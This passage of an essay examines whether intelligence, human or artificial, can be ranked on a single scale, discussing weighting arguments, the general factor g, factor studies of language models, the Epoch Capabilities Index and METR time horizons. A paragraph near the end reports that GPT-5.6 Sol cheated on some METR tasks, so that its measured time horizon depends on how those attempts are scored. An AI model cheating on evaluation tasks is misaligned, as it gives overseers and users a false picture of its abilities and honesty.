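Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against a single scale by imagining how someone would construct one. The designer would list the kinds of task, decide how much each counts, measure a system's performance on all of them and combine the results into a number. One such model, Model X, might give the system a score of 3.56, but there would always be another, Model Y, that was about as plausible and gave it a very different score.

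Suppose we score calculation, recall of facts, and coping with unfamiliar situations, each from 0 to 10. A person scores 6, 6 and 6, and a machine scores 9, 9 and 2. Here are four ways to combine the scores.

| Rule | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6 | 6.7 |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Cube root of the three marks multiplied together | 6 | 5.5 |
| Lowest mark | 6 | 2 |

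With equal weights, the machine scores higher than the person. With the second set of weights, the machine scores 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8, and the person scores higher. However the rest of the weight is split between the other two abilities, the ranking changes when coping with unfamiliar situations counts for three-sevenths of the total, or about 43%. So two people who agree about every measurement can disagree about whether the machine or the person is more intelligent because one gives coping with unfamiliar situations a weight of 40% and the other gives it 45%.

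Under the last two rules, a serious weakness drags down the whole score, which many people would find reasonable in a measure of general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for such rules but think they only add to the number of plausible models. The third rule treats the abilities equally and still reverses the result of the first.

Even with equal weights, the average depends on how we divide up the abilities. We could split coping with unfamiliar situations into learning a new game, finding the way in a strange town and calming an angry customer. If the machine scores 2 at each, its marks become 9, 9, 2, 2 and 2, and its average of 4.8 puts it behind the person. This split has the same effect as giving the original ability a weight of 0.6. No fact about the world settles whether finding the way in a strange town is one ability, half of one or several.

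It isn't even clear which abilities count as intelligence. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers found when they tried to build machines that could do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this ability and solving verbal puzzles form a natural unit. But leaving it out would exclude much of what most people's brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

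They also think that the usual lists favour humans. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, so why are they not the standard? People achieve almost none of their goals in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and they can't sense electrical fields in water. Calling a language model unintelligent because its server had no power in the desert would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by our performance in its environment.

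Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that anything able to use information to reach its goals, however simple, can succeed in some environments. On their definition, a bar-code reader with the goal of reporting numbers therefore has a little intelligence. They can say "a little", which seems to compare the device with other things, because they accept some comparisons while rejecting a complete ranking. Chess machines, they write, are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and the same must be true of bar-code readers. A complete ranking would also have to rank the person and the machine in the table against each other.

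Part of their argument depends on how strongly abilities are correlated, which is an empirical question. If agents that were good at one thing were usually good at everything else, profiles like 9, 9 and 2 would be rare, and nearly all reasonable weights would rank agents in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say a single number loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that humans have several fairly separate intelligences, though other psychologists dispute it.

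If intelligence is many abilities rather than one, we can infer little about a system's intelligence from a single mistake. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person sees the difference, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, gives it an absurd label. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics have taken such errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would put a program far below us on a single scale, but if there are many abilities, it shows only a blind spot, and optical illusions show that we have them too. By the same reasoning, a machine's high score on an IQ test does not show that it can do much else.

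### A machine that is better at everything

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He had no settled view on whether intelligence has one dimension, but he argued that "smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if it has several. His example was playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten because each is far better at every one of those skills.

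Suppose a later version of the machine scores 9, 9 and 7. It beats the person by at least one point whatever the weights, and it also wins under the other two rules in the table. This is called dominance, and it makes the argument about weights irrelevant to this pair. Neither version of the machine has a profile like the person's, which illustrates Schneider's point. Felten expected machines to overtake people in more and more dimensions over time, so there would be no single date on which they became smarter than people.

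His reply refutes Kelly's claim that the concept is meaningless, but it does not establish a single scale, because the first version of the machine still has no fixed rank above or below the person.

A reader of Felten's post wrote that we know more or less what skills a centre fielder needs, but asked whether we know which skills make up intelligence. This matters in the three-ability example, where the machine's 7 for unfamiliar situations might be the average of 9 for learning a new game, 9 for finding its way in a strange town and 3 for calming an angry customer. If the person scores 6 at each of these, the machine no longer dominates. The more finely we divide the abilities, the more likely we are to find one at which the weaker party does better.

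A person does not dominate even a bar-code reader if the list of tasks includes reading bar codes, and an equally trivial task could keep a machine from dominating people. A machine might surpass everyone in physics, law and medicine, but a woman might still be better at recognising her sister's footsteps on the stairs. If every possible task counts, hardly anything dominates anything else. Felten's reply therefore depends on a list of tasks that matter, and so does the ordinary judgement that people are more intelligent than bar-code readers.

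Bostrom's definition of superintelligence seems to provide one. It requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows for exceptions such as the footsteps, and "of interest" presumably excludes reading bar codes. Bostrom knew he needed these qualifications. He pointed out that bats interpret sonar better than people and that calculators beat us at arithmetic, but he did not think this made either superior to us.

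But the phrase doesn't specify whose interest counts. A supermarket has a great interest in reading bar codes, and it bought the reader because people are too slow. Saying that the task isn't of intellectual interest because a cheap device can do it would make the definition impossible to satisfy. If a domain stopped being of interest whenever a machine excelled at it, the only domains left would be those in which people were still ahead, and no machine could ever exceed us in virtually all of them. The list of domains therefore has to be fixed before anyone looks at how well machines do in them.

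People with a definite purpose can often list the abilities that matter to them. Someone who worries about losing control of an AI system, for example, can list the abilities that would make it dangerous, such as persuading people, breaking into computers and doing scientific research. That list has nothing to do with bar codes and doesn't change when machines improve. So a definition of intelligence can reasonably refer to "domains of interest" if somebody will specify the domains for a purpose, but the phrase hides a choice when people use it as though it described a fact about minds in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly conclude that general intelligence is always relative to "the range of goals and environments of interest".

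Bostrom also wrote in 2014 that the best AI system was far below people "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". That claim doesn't need a single scale either, because it holds as long as every reasonable metric puts the system far below people. Reasonable metrics all give that result for a machine that plays chess and does little else, but they give different results for a machine with marks of 9, 9 and 2.

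### Pinker and Aaronson on superintelligence

In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange in which he and the psychologist Steven Pinker disagreed about whether superintelligence was a coherent idea. Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin had noticed that Pinker defended the general factor, or g, the single statistical quantity that best summarises people's scores on many positively correlated tests. She asked why, if g measures something real in people, we can't imagine much more of it.

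Pinker answered that g describes differences within the small range that people occupy. He compared it to the overall rating *Consumer Reports* gives a car. A car with a more powerful engine may well have better suspension and a better sound system too, so one rating can summarise all three. But nobody could learn how engines work from the rating, or design a "supervehicle" by extending it. He added that if superintelligence meant enormous scores on the parts of an IQ test, machines had achieved it in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

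Pinker then compared superintelligence to the superpowers of Superman, who flies, sees through walls and has immense strength. Machines can fly, produce X-ray images and lift great weights, but each relies on its own technology. There is no single thing called "superpower" that explains them all or that engineers could increase. Pinker granted that we would recognise a superpowered or superintelligent being if we met one, but he didn't expect to meet either.

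Aaronson took up this concession. By "coherent" he meant that we could recognise the thing if we saw it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, though physics forbids it, but a square circle is not. If we could recognise a superintelligence, the remaining question was whether one could exist, and he saw no reason why not. He argued that the width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy had limited human intelligence, and that evolution had not designed us for algebraic number theory. He would be surprised if we were anywhere near the physical limit.

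Aaronson first described superintelligence as something that is to the mathematician John von Neumann, in understanding and insight, as von Neumann was to an average person. Treating those two gaps as equal requires at least an interval scale, which is more than most defenders of a single scale can supply. He also described it as devices that do "everything important that we can do, much better than we can". This requires only that the devices outperform us on every important task, which is much easier to defend.

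Pinker replied that by "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic making the same objection to computers, asking why one device should make calls, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations, as if a single superpower lay behind them all. The sceptic would have been right that each task was very hard, but wrong to think that the device made no sense.

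The example is a good one because the ability to run any program turned out to be such a superpower. Pinker's counterexample was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s. It was physically possible but would have been very hard to make and hardly worth having. He thought that building a machine to surpass people at everything might be similar, since years of heavily funded work had not solved even driving. Aaronson thought that the best self-driving cars were already close to human drivers in safety, and that much of the disagreement was about timing.

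Pinker's argument does count against one use of the single scale, which is to explain why a machine succeeds. People who say that a machine will cure diseases because it is so intelligent treat intelligence as a cause. If the machine worked by forty unrelated mechanisms, "intelligence" would only summarize what they achieved, like the rating of the car, and raising it would mean improving forty different things. Aaronson's machine that does everything important better than we can would still rank above us on the scale, however it worked.

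### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

A similar dispute began in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". Fast Company (2025) quotes him as saying that we are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many we can't imagine.

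LeCun's example was chess. He said people "suck" at it because choosing a move well means exploring a huge tree of possible continuations, and they don't have the memory for that.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but thought the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both brains and the large models behind today's AI products approximate Turing machines, a Turing machine being an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He was impressed that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

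Hassabis's appeal to theory doesn't distinguish people from much simpler things. The chip in a modern bar-code reader could also carry out any computation with a new program and unlimited memory. He was talking about learning, which requires more, but learning is also easy with unlimited time. Smith's program, which tries all possible rivals and keeps the best, would eventually learn almost anything, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. People are unusual in how much they learn in a few years from limited experience.

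His remark about inventing chess is more persuasive. People are very bad at reading bar codes, but they invented the bar code and its reader, and no bar-code reader has invented anything. This is hard to see in a table of marks that gives reading bar codes and inventing them a row each. Invention lets people make up for their failures at other tasks, which is a reason to give it more weight even if, as LeCun could reply, it is one more task at which people happen to do well. That reason doesn't depend on favouring our own species.

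In February 2026, LeCun and his co-authors answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that people have either general or universal intelligence. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, they say, real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They even ask whether Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is any good at chess. They answer that he is good for a human, but that it isn't hard to write programs that play much better.

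They also argue that full generality is impossible, because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. That is true if it splits the energy equally, but it could give half to one task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the one after, and so on, and every task would get something. More importantly, tasks overlap. A child who learns to read has prepared for thousands of later tasks. The argument does show that no finite system can be excellent at everything, which Hassabis had already accepted.

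Some of the disagreement is about whether "general" is absolute or comparative. No road is perfectly flat, but Dutch roads are still flatter than Swiss ones. Fast Company reports a similar objection from researchers who say that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with "machine savants like calculators". LeCun and Hassabis can both accept that a person is far more general than a calculator or a bar-code reader, but not general without limit.

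The dispute also had little to do with either man's view of existing AI. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both had said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis thought current systems were "nowhere near" it. Their expectations were much further apart by May. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Hassabis then thought AGI possible within five years. LeCun suggested that language models are not intelligent at all, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. That is a thick definition, close to Chollet's, and it would also exclude the bar-code reader.

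Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field should aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. Such an intelligence could learn to exceed people at anything important that they do, and could also do useful things that they can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. This avoids claiming that any system is fully general, but someone still has to choose the tasks. One system may learn languages faster and another may learn surgery faster, and a hospital and a translation agency would disagree about which is more important. Bostrom's definition leaves the same choice open with the phrase "of interest".

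## Whether abilities rise and fall together in people and in AI models

The machine with marks of 9, 9 and 2 ranked above or below the person with three marks of 6, depending on how the marks were weighted. If abilities usually rise and fall together, such cases are rare and a single number loses little information.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. A correlation of 1 means that one score determines the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that high scores on one test don't tend to go with either high or low scores on the other. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the correlation also determines how often two tests rank a pair of people in the same order. With a correlation of 0.5, two-thirds of the time the person who scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other.

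### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that one underlying quantity, general intelligence or g, explained the correlations. Later researchers found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores.

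The first component is a weighted total of the test scores, with the weights chosen to make people's totals differ as much as possible while the squares of the weights add up to 1. Suppose people take three tests, each score has a variance of 1, and every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r. The variances of the three tests add up to 3, and by symmetry the first component weights the tests equally. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of 3 + 6r, which is 3 for the tests themselves and 2r for each of the three pairs. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this by 3, so the first component has a variance of 1 + 2r. That is 2 of the 3 units of variance, or 67%, when the correlations are 0.5, and 1.4 of the 3, or 47%, when they are 0.2.

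| Correlation between tests | First component, three tests | First component, ten tests | Two tests agree on who is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% | 80% |

A 47% share of the variance is within the usual human range, but three tests can reach it with very weak correlations, since three unrelated tests already give 33%. With ten tests, a share of 40–60% corresponds to average correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56. At those levels, someone who beats another person on one test loses to them on a second test 31–39% of the time. Even where the evidence for g is strong, g is a poor guide to any one ability.

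It is a much better guide to overall standing. Krakauer cites research in which independently constructed sets of tests yielded general factors that correlated above 0.95, which implies that two sets would rank about nine in ten pairs of people in the same order. The weights also matter less for people than for the person and the machine. If three abilities correlate at 0.5 with one another, equal weights and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give the same order for 91% of pairs, compared with 84% if the abilities are unrelated.

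Test scores also predict academic success, job performance, health and length of life, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025). But abilities don't all rise and fall together as a person ages. Fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, declines, while crystallised ability, which depends on knowledge such as vocabulary, increases.

### Rival explanations of the general factor

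In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven "primary mental abilities" in place of one general ability, including verbal fluency, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. Psychologists at first treated his theory and Spearman's as opposites, but Pothos and Widdows explain that a hierarchy can accommodate both. John Carroll's version, based on a large survey of earlier studies, has g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

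Howard Gardner's list is more varied and includes musical, interpersonal, spatial and linguistic intelligence. The abilities on such a list may still be strongly correlated, so the list does not show that one number is inadequate, but tests that leave out music and tact cannot show that these correlate with the rest. Pothos and Widdows note that intelligence testing developed around written answers to set questions, and other critics complain that g emphasises analytical reasoning at the expense of creative and practical reasoning. The 40–60% figure therefore describes the abilities that psychologists have usually tested.

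Test scores can correlate positively without a general ability, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their correlation will be about 25/50, or 0.5. The first principal component of three such tests accounts for 67% of the variance, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability.

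Mutual reinforcement could have the same effect. A child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, so two abilities that were independent at first become correlated as the child grows up. The psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2006.

Some psychologists look for a common cause in processing speed, which they sometimes measure with tasks as simple as judging whether two lines are the same length. Others favour working memory, which correlates highly with reasoning. But speed and memory are also processes that many tests would share, so this evidence fits Thomson's theory nearly as well.

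Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern of correlations between abilities, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. Ranking people requires only psychometric g, but the difference matters when people extend the scale to machines. If g were one resource in the brain, a machine might have more of it. If the correlations come from overlapping processes or from the way children develop, there is no reason to expect them in a machine built differently.

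### Why a lone bar-code reader has no g

A person's g score measures their position relative to a group. To calculate it, a psychologist takes the person's score on each test, subtracts the group's average, divides by the group's standard deviation, and adds the results, weighted according to the correlations between tests in that group. A lone bar-code reader has no group to be compared with, so it can't be given a g score. A thousand identical readers couldn't be scored either, because they would all get the same result on each test. The standard deviations would be zero, and calculating the correlations would mean dividing zero by zero.

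If bar-code readers differed from one another, they could have their own general factor. Those with weak lasers might do worse on smudged, crumpled and distant labels, which would make the three scores correlated. The best reader might then be two standard deviations above the average. A shop could use these scores to decide which reader to buy, but not to tell whether any of them was intelligent or how they compared with a cashier.

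Mixing bar-code readers with people produces a large factor simply because the people outscore the readers on every test. Suppose 100 people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and reasoning, and their scores on each test average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 and no correlation between tests. If 100 bar-code readers that score 0 on everything are added, the correlation between each pair of tests becomes 0.93, and the first component accounts for 95% of the variance. That component mostly separates the people from the readers. Among the people, a good score on one test still does not help predict scores on the others.

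Pinker relied on the same feature of g when he said that asking for the IQ of GPT-3, a language model, or AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, "makes no sense". Aaronson supported Constantin's view that g might still be meaningful beyond the human range by mentioning that g correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. That correlation is some evidence that g reflects something real in people, but it can't be used to assign a value of g to a machine, which has no cortex. Pinker's objection is weaker for language models today than it was in 2022, because many of them now take the same tests. Researchers can treat them as a population and look for a general factor.

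### A general factor among language models

The factor studies of 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest, because they came before most of today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the largest of these studies that Krakauer cites, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 models on 12 benchmarks in 2024 and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They found little evidence of fluid ability and preferred to call the factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence".

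Krakauer's own study, from April 2026, covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers did not report every score for every model, so the study has only 42% of the possible scores. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common for him to calculate the correlation between every pair. All 28 correlations were positive, and their average was 0.82. At that level, two benchmarks would rank a pair of models in opposite orders only about one time in five.

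Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and advanced science (GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores, compared with 20% if the five benchmarks were unrelated. This looks like a much stronger general factor than the one in people.

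However, the group of models is rather like the mixture of people and bar-code readers. Later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, because developers built each model to improve on its predecessors. A psychologist who gave the same tests to children aged five to fifteen would also find a very large general factor, and most of it would be due to older children doing better on all the tests.

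To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark by release date and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. The remaining differences were still positively correlated for all ten pairs of core benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So a model that is better at mathematics than others of its date also tends to be better at programming and science.

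A straight line doesn't remove the effect of model size, because developers release large and small models in the same month, and the large ones are usually better at everything. Krakauer had the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for only 13 of the 39 models, so he could not easily have corrected for size. A customer who wants to rank models can rely on abilities rising together with size, whatever the reason, but this doesn't show that models have one underlying capacity, because a larger network trained on more text could have room for more separate skills.

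### Did the factor weaken?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since. He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component in each, using four benchmarks. He repeated the calculation with GPQA Diamond added for the periods that had enough models.

| Period | Models with scores on four benchmarks | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
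|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | – |

The fall from 92% to 64% is the most striking result, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if there were no pattern. Krakauer says he cannot test this result statistically and treats it as a description of those models.

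The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is better supported, though it is based on seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, for example in programming or long chains of reasoning, instead of all following the same recipe. He argues that general improvement over time cannot explain it, because models within a six-month period have almost no time to improve. But his earlier period lasted thirteen months, and he estimates that competition mathematics scores rose by 34 points a year, so those scores could have changed a great deal within that period.

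The later models' scores were also closer together, and that alone can weaken correlations. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark combines one general ability, with a variance of 100, and an ability specific to that benchmark, with a variance of 10. The correlation between benchmarks is then 100/110, or 0.91, and the first component of five benchmarks accounts for 93% of the variance. If the standard deviation of the general ability halves, its variance falls to 25, the correlation to 25/35, or 0.71, and the first component's share to 77%. These are almost exactly Krakauer's figures, although no model in the example has specialised. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and some narrowing is likely as models approach full marks.

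He also shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models 10,000 times to see how large the components would be by chance. The first component was larger than chance would explain in all seven analyses, but the second never was. The study therefore gives good evidence of a general factor in its sample, but only weak evidence of a second factor.

When Krakauer subtracts the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the core benchmarks become negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He concludes that models improve in some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction makes negative correlations almost inevitable, because a model that is above its own overall level on some benchmarks must be below it on others. For five equally weighted benchmarks whose remaining variances are equal, the average correlation has to be −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs. The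 individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science are still positively correlated after the subtraction, as are school arithmetic and programming. This suggests groups of related abilities under the general factor, much as Carroll found in people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives each AI model one number. The research organisation Epoch AI adapted the method from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch post, describes an index built from nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

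expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It can still compare two models with no benchmark in common if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

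Two of the benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, which consists of Chollet's puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For a model with an ECI of 150, the exponent on ARC-AGI is −0.21 × (150 − 145.4), or about −0.97. Since e^(−0.97) is about 0.38, the expected score is 1/1.38, or 72%.

| Model | ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
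|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 84% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 91% | Over 99% |

The value for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 167 in September 2026. A later edition lowered this to 166, because each new batch of results slightly changes the whole fit. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic. That was higher than predicted by the trend among reasoning models before Astra. The same model also led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a separate one-number ranking, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

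Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero is therefore arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, and it makes no sense to call Fable 5.2 38% more capable than GPT-4. Differences between scores are meaningful, because ten extra points multiply the odds of success on ARC-AGI by about 8 and on WeirdML by about 2.2, wherever on the scale the model starts. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, every ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive". But this depends on the choice of formula. We could stretch the upper part of the scale for both models and benchmarks, and adjust the formula so that it predicted exactly the same scores. The models would stay in the same order, but jumps that used to be equal would now differ in size.

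Small gaps may also be due to chance. In one edition, Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECI of 149.9, with an uncertainty range of 146.6 to 152.6, so nobody could tell whether it was above or below GPT-5. Epoch has since changed its statistical method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

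The index's formula contains one capability for each model, so it would produce one number even if the models had two unrelated abilities. The index's existence therefore does not show that AI models have a single general ability. Epoch's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering are more informative. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 in mathematics, then a record, but 164 in software engineering, below the earlier Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Overall, Astra led Fable by 166 to 164. A mathematician and a programmer could reasonably disagree about which model was better, but both would rank both models far above GPT-4.

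Benchmarks can also miss an ability that lags behind the rest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve over repeated attempts at a complex board game, and reported that they struggled to learn from experience. Wang and Chollet define intelligence by adaptation or learning, so for them this would be a more serious weakness than a low mark in mathematics.

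Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A bar-code reader would get no ECI, because Epoch includes a model only if it scores between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks, and the reader would score zero on every one.

### Time horizons and perplexity

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. This length is the model's time horizon. It has a true zero, so one horizon can be twice another, but having twice the horizon doesn't make a model twice as intelligent, just as being able to run twice as far doesn't make a person twice as fit.

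According to Epoch's FAQ, when the ECI was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. That is some evidence that the two measures track the same improvement, but the relationship may not hold for newer models, whose horizons are harder to measure. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The longest figure is about 24 times the shortest, or more than four and a half doublings. By Epoch's rule, that corresponds to about 23 points on the ECI, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

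More testing alone would not settle how to score a model's cheating. A student who breaks into the examiner's office and copies the answers has shown some ability, but not the one the exam was meant to test. An employer who wants honest work will count cheating as a failure, while someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions may want to know how often it got the answer by any means.

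In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another common measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki would measure it in the base model, before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal but objected that measuring the base model leaves out at least half of what determines a model's ability. He also pointed out that scores depend on how each developer divides text into pieces.

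OpenAI's figures illustrate the first objection. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they were almost three years apart. Yet the ECI had already risen by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Mowshowitz attributes most of that rise to better training after the base model was complete. So a measure of problem-solving can show substantial progress when a measure of prediction shows little.

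### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Since single measures can disagree so much, some researchers would rather stop trying to measure intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality, the breadth and reliability of a model's performance. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests:

- **Generality:** a system should do well across a broad range of tasks.
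- **Stability:** a fixed set of tasks can represent all the tasks that matter.
- **Realism:** there is a real property, intelligence, that explains success on the tasks.

They keep generality and reject the other two. To define generality, they start with a probability distribution over tasks and take the model's expected score on a task drawn from that distribution. If a robot scores 0.8 at handball, 0.5 at badminton and 0.1 at polo, and the sports have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its expected score is (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.57.

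A thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play sports is meant to show that generality does not depend on the other assumptions. The stability engineer trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The realism engineer looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" but finds that no finite list of numbers can capture the conflicting demands of the sports. The generality engineer trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The case against stability is sound. The case against realism fails because Dhar and colleagues allow the underlying property to be a list of any finite length, and a list with one number for each sport would capture the robot's performance perfectly. The narrower claim that a single number would fail might still be true.

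Their reply to people who think intelligence is real is more convincing. They argue that a system that does well on one task may do well on others because the tasks make overlapping demands, so we need not add a hidden property to explain the correlations. Thomson's imaginary mind with its 100 processes shows that this explanation is possible, though not that it is true of people or language models. Someone who only wants to know how a model will perform can leave that question open.

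The proposal drops the idea of a hidden property but keeps the single scale, since it still gives every model a number and ranks any two of them. The probabilities of the tasks are weights that somebody has to choose. Universal intelligence has much the same form, with weights that come from the length of computer programs. Dhar and colleagues prove that averaging over more independent tasks makes the estimate more accurate, so testing on 16 tasks instead of one cuts the error to about a quarter. This helps us estimate the average for a given set of weights, but it doesn't help us choose the weights.

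They also recognise that an average can hide important differences. One model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore plot the share of tasks that a model solves at each level of difficulty, ψ(h), and measure how widely its successes are spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h is difficulty and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. They define generality in this second sense as 1/S, so that a model with less scattered successes counts as more general.

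Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 4. Machine A solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder. Machine B solves every task up to difficulty 1 and every task between 3 and 4. Both solve half the range, but A's generality is 1.22 and B's is 0.46, as intended. Machine C solves every task, including all those that A and B solve, but its generality is only 0.43 because its successes are spread over the whole range. A bar-code reader that solves one in a million of the tasks below difficulty 1 has a generality of about 3,500, because it has so few successes that S is tiny.

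Dhar and colleagues intend people to use this figure only alongside the model's performance, on which C easily beats the reader. But a measure of generality should not put a bar-code reader above a machine that can do everything. A better measure would be how sharply success falls as tasks get harder, which would not penalise C for solving the hard ones.

One argument that intelligence benchmarks mislead is that models often rank differently on ARC-AGI than on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Some differences are expected even between closely related tests, since two tests with a correlation of 0.82 still put one pair of test-takers in five in the opposite order. But a business that wants a model its customers will like should test for that directly rather than rely on puzzle scores.

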